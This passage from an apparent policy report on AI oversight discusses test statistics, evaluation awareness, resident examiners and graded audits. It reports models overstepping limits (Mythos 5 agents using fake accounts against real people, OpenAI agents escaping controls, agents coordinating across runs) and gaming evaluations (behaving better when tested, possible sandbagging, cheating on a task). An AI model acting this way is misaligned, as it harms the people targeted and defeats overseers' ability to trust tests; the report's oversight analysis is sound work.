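AISI investigated further and published its findings in October, alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the dispute as being over whether training had improved the newer models or they had detected that they were being evaluated. A supervisor that read only the developer's account might not have learned of the disagreement.

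### What a clean result can show

Suppose that a supervisor puts a model through 300 independent tests and sees no dangerous act. If the model acts dangerously in a share p of such cases, the probability of seeing none is

(1 − p)^300.

For p = 1%, this is about 5%, so the supervisor can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1%. A rate of 1% would mean 10,000 dangerous acts in a million similar uses.

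A run of n tests with no dangerous behavior rules out rates of such behavior above roughly 3/n. To show that a model acts dangerously less than once in a million uses, the supervisor would need about three million tests without a dangerous result.

AISI's 122 runs were far too few for that, and they were meant to measure hacking skill. The five models that never misbehaved in the test had 44 runs between them. If each had about nine, the true rate of misbehavior for any one of them could be as high as 28%. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs. So the test can't show that any one of the five was safer than Mythos 5, although it would be surprising if all of them were just as bad.

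The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, and AISI's were not. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Some of the nine bad runs may have happened because of an earlier one. Correlated tests provide less information than the same number of independent ones, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

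No supervisor is likely to run three million long hacking tests, but developers already hold records on that scale. Of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched, an initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The limit here is how much the search catches. If a search finds a share d of the dangerous acts in n records, a clean result rules out only rates above about

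3/(n × d).

If a search that catches half of all dangerous acts finds none in three million records, the true rate could still be as high as two in a million. Examiners can estimate the share of dangerous acts a search catches by having people read a random sample of the records or by using a different company's model to search them again. They should not rely on one of the developer's models to judge another, since both may miss the same acts.

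### When the model suspects a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. Test awareness, a model's recognition that it may be undergoing a test, makes this assumption doubtful. A driver who slows down at every speed camera can pass 300 of them without a fine and still speed elsewhere. Similarly, a model's good test results may not show how it behaves outside tests.

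AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If the same were true of 300 tests that found no misbehaviour, only 12 would show how the model behaves when it does not consider that possibility. Twelve such results are consistent with a misbehaviour rate of up to 22%.

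That is close to a worst case, because it treats the other 288 tests as worthless. A model can suspect it is being tested and still act as it otherwise would. It may also suspect this during real work, in which case the tests are more representative than they look. The supervisor needs to know how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, and there is less evidence on that.

Anthropic's reviewers concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because a supervisor can't correct a test result for the effect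 without knowing its size and direction.

A small experiment shows how such a correction could work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, posted on the same forum, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. If awareness of being tested also made dangerous acts about five times rarer, 300 tests without a dangerous act would be consistent with a rate of up to about 5% outside tests, not 1%. The experiment used one task, peralice calls the work very tentative, and cheating on a benchmark is very different from attacking a company. But developers could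 run the same comparison on many tasks, and supervisors should ask them to.

A model that recognizes it is being tested might also perform below its best on capability tests if it predicts that a high score will have consequences. This possibility makes a failed attempt even weaker evidence than usual that the model lacks the capability.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, so test awareness weakens reassuring results the most. Examiners can give less weight to clean test results and more to records of ordinary work. They should also report, next to every result, how often the model seemed to suspect a test. AISI's finding about Mythos 5 is still useful because AISI saw misconduct, even though it couldn't establish when its agents realised that they were dealing with real people.

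### Continuing access and resident examiners

A single evaluation before release also misses what happens over weeks of use. Anthropic reviewed Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting its staff use it widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that oversight should rely less on testing before deployment and more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them live and renewing their authorisation regularly.

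The argument is persuasive for loss of control, which may depend on a long series of events that testers did not think to simulate. It is weaker for a skill such as designing a biological weapon. A supervisor would want to know about such a skill before anyone used the model, rather than wait for it to appear in the logs.

With Anthropic's cooperation, AISI simulated the use of models for safety research inside a company and tested whether pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 would sabotage the work. Simulations like this are safer than waiting for real sabotage, but a model may recognise them as tests.

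Supervisors would learn more from resident examiners, whom American regulators already station permanently in the largest banks and at nuclear power plants. A few engineers employed by the supervisor could work at a frontier developer, where they could read the logs of agents at work, attend the meetings that decide whether to use a new model, and call in specialists when something looked odd. They would know about a model in internal use within days instead of waiting for a quarterly summary.

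OpenAI's escaped agents are a good case for judging whether resident examiners would help. An examiner might have taken as long as OpenAI did, eight weeks, to understand the agents' messages. But an examiner whose only job was to look for agents getting past controls would have had more reason to ask about the messages, and could have told the supervisor without OpenAI's permission.

Residents have disadvantages. Managers may take sensitive conversations elsewhere, and customers may assume that a model is safe because officials work in the building. A resident also sees one company's habits every day and can come to regard them as normal. The best arrangement is probably a few residents at each of the leading developers, plus a visiting team that tests every substantially stronger model. The visiting team can ask the residents where to look and question practices that they have come to accept.

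These examinations would have to differ from bank examinations in two other ways. The examiners' inventory should include unreleased models and the versions saved during training. Examiners also need the power to read records from before release, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents happened.

### Graded audits

Private auditors could do some of this work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance, from an audit of particular systems over a limited period at the lowest level to continuous verification at the highest, which should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors.

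The grades are useful because "independently audited" can describe very different amounts of scrutiny. One auditor may have spent a week with the public version of a model, while another had months with its weights and logs. If both found nothing, a supervisor could tell from the grades which result to take seriously. Illinois could also use the grades to specify how deep its compulsory audits must go from 2028, and raise the requirement as auditors gain experience.

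But customers may read a grade as a measure of how safe the model is, when it describes how thoroughly the auditors looked. A developer could advertise a clean audit at the lowest level and never attempt a higher one. A supervisor could prevent this by setting a minimum level for each developer based on what its models can do. The highest level also looks distant, because it requires access that the Commission can demand but private auditors have to negotiate, and because even an honest developer's model might mislead the auditors if it can tell it is being tested.

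The paper's contributors come from 27 organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. These three have useful experience, but they also have some interest in the outcome because they could end up doing such audits. Audits would still need to address the problem seen in Gujarat, where the plants chose and paid their own auditors.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors for the American hacking tests. These centres don't depend on developers for money, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. Several work mainly for the Defense Department, which also wants to use powerful AI, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the government.

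### Security, secrets, expertise and closeness

Developers' strongest objection is that testing creates its own dangers. AISI's agents targeted real people from a government's computers. AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its evaluations at about the start of October, after tightening internet access, introducing live monitoring and changing how it designs tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). For about two months, one of the world's most experienced government testers could not do some of its most important work. A new supervisor would probably make similar mistakes.

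Supervisors can reduce the danger by testing models on the developer's own computers, so that the weights never leave the building. Testing there conflicts with the Commission's power to switch off the developer's logging, because somebody has to notice if an agent misbehaves. AISI learned of its incident from network monitoring. When the Commission turns off the developer's logs, it should keep its own complete logs and have its staff watch them live.

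Trade secrets are easier to protect. Testers can usually find out whether a model can attack a hospital without knowing how the developer trained it. The Commission must assess its outside experts' security before appointing them, and the experts must keep what they learn confidential. A provider can also object to an expert who lacks independence or the necessary skills. With these protections in place, trade secrecy justifies limiting what testers publish or take away with them, but not denying them access to the model.

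The shortage of expertise is harder to solve, because the people who can run these tests are the ones developers most want to hire. But there are few leading developers. If there were six, with four resident examiners at each and a visiting team of 20, a supervisor would need 44 specialists. Hiring that many would be expensive but possible for the EU or the United States, and unrealistic for California and Illinois to do separately. Governments could divide the work, with one testing for hacking and another for biological weapons, and accept each other's results. They should still repeat a few of each other's tests, or an error by one would mislead all of them.

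Specialists who work with developers every day may also grow too close to them. They share friends and professional interests with the people they examine, and may hope to work for them later. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and the expert must stay independent during the appointment. But its rules on experts' independence set no waiting period before an expert can go to work for a provider, although future work is the stronger temptation. Outside experts need a waiting period as much as officials do, and supervisors should move resident examiners to a different developer every few years.

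Testing by agreement makes it harder for testers to keep their distance from developers, because a tester that embarrasses a developer may not get the next model. AISI did publish a damaging account of Mythos 5, so this pressure can't be overwhelming, but outsiders can't know which tests it decided not to propose. A tester with a legal right of access has less to lose by being blunt. It should also publish its disagreements with developers, as AISI and Anthropic did over the newer models, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a tester that never disagrees publicly is still looking for problems.
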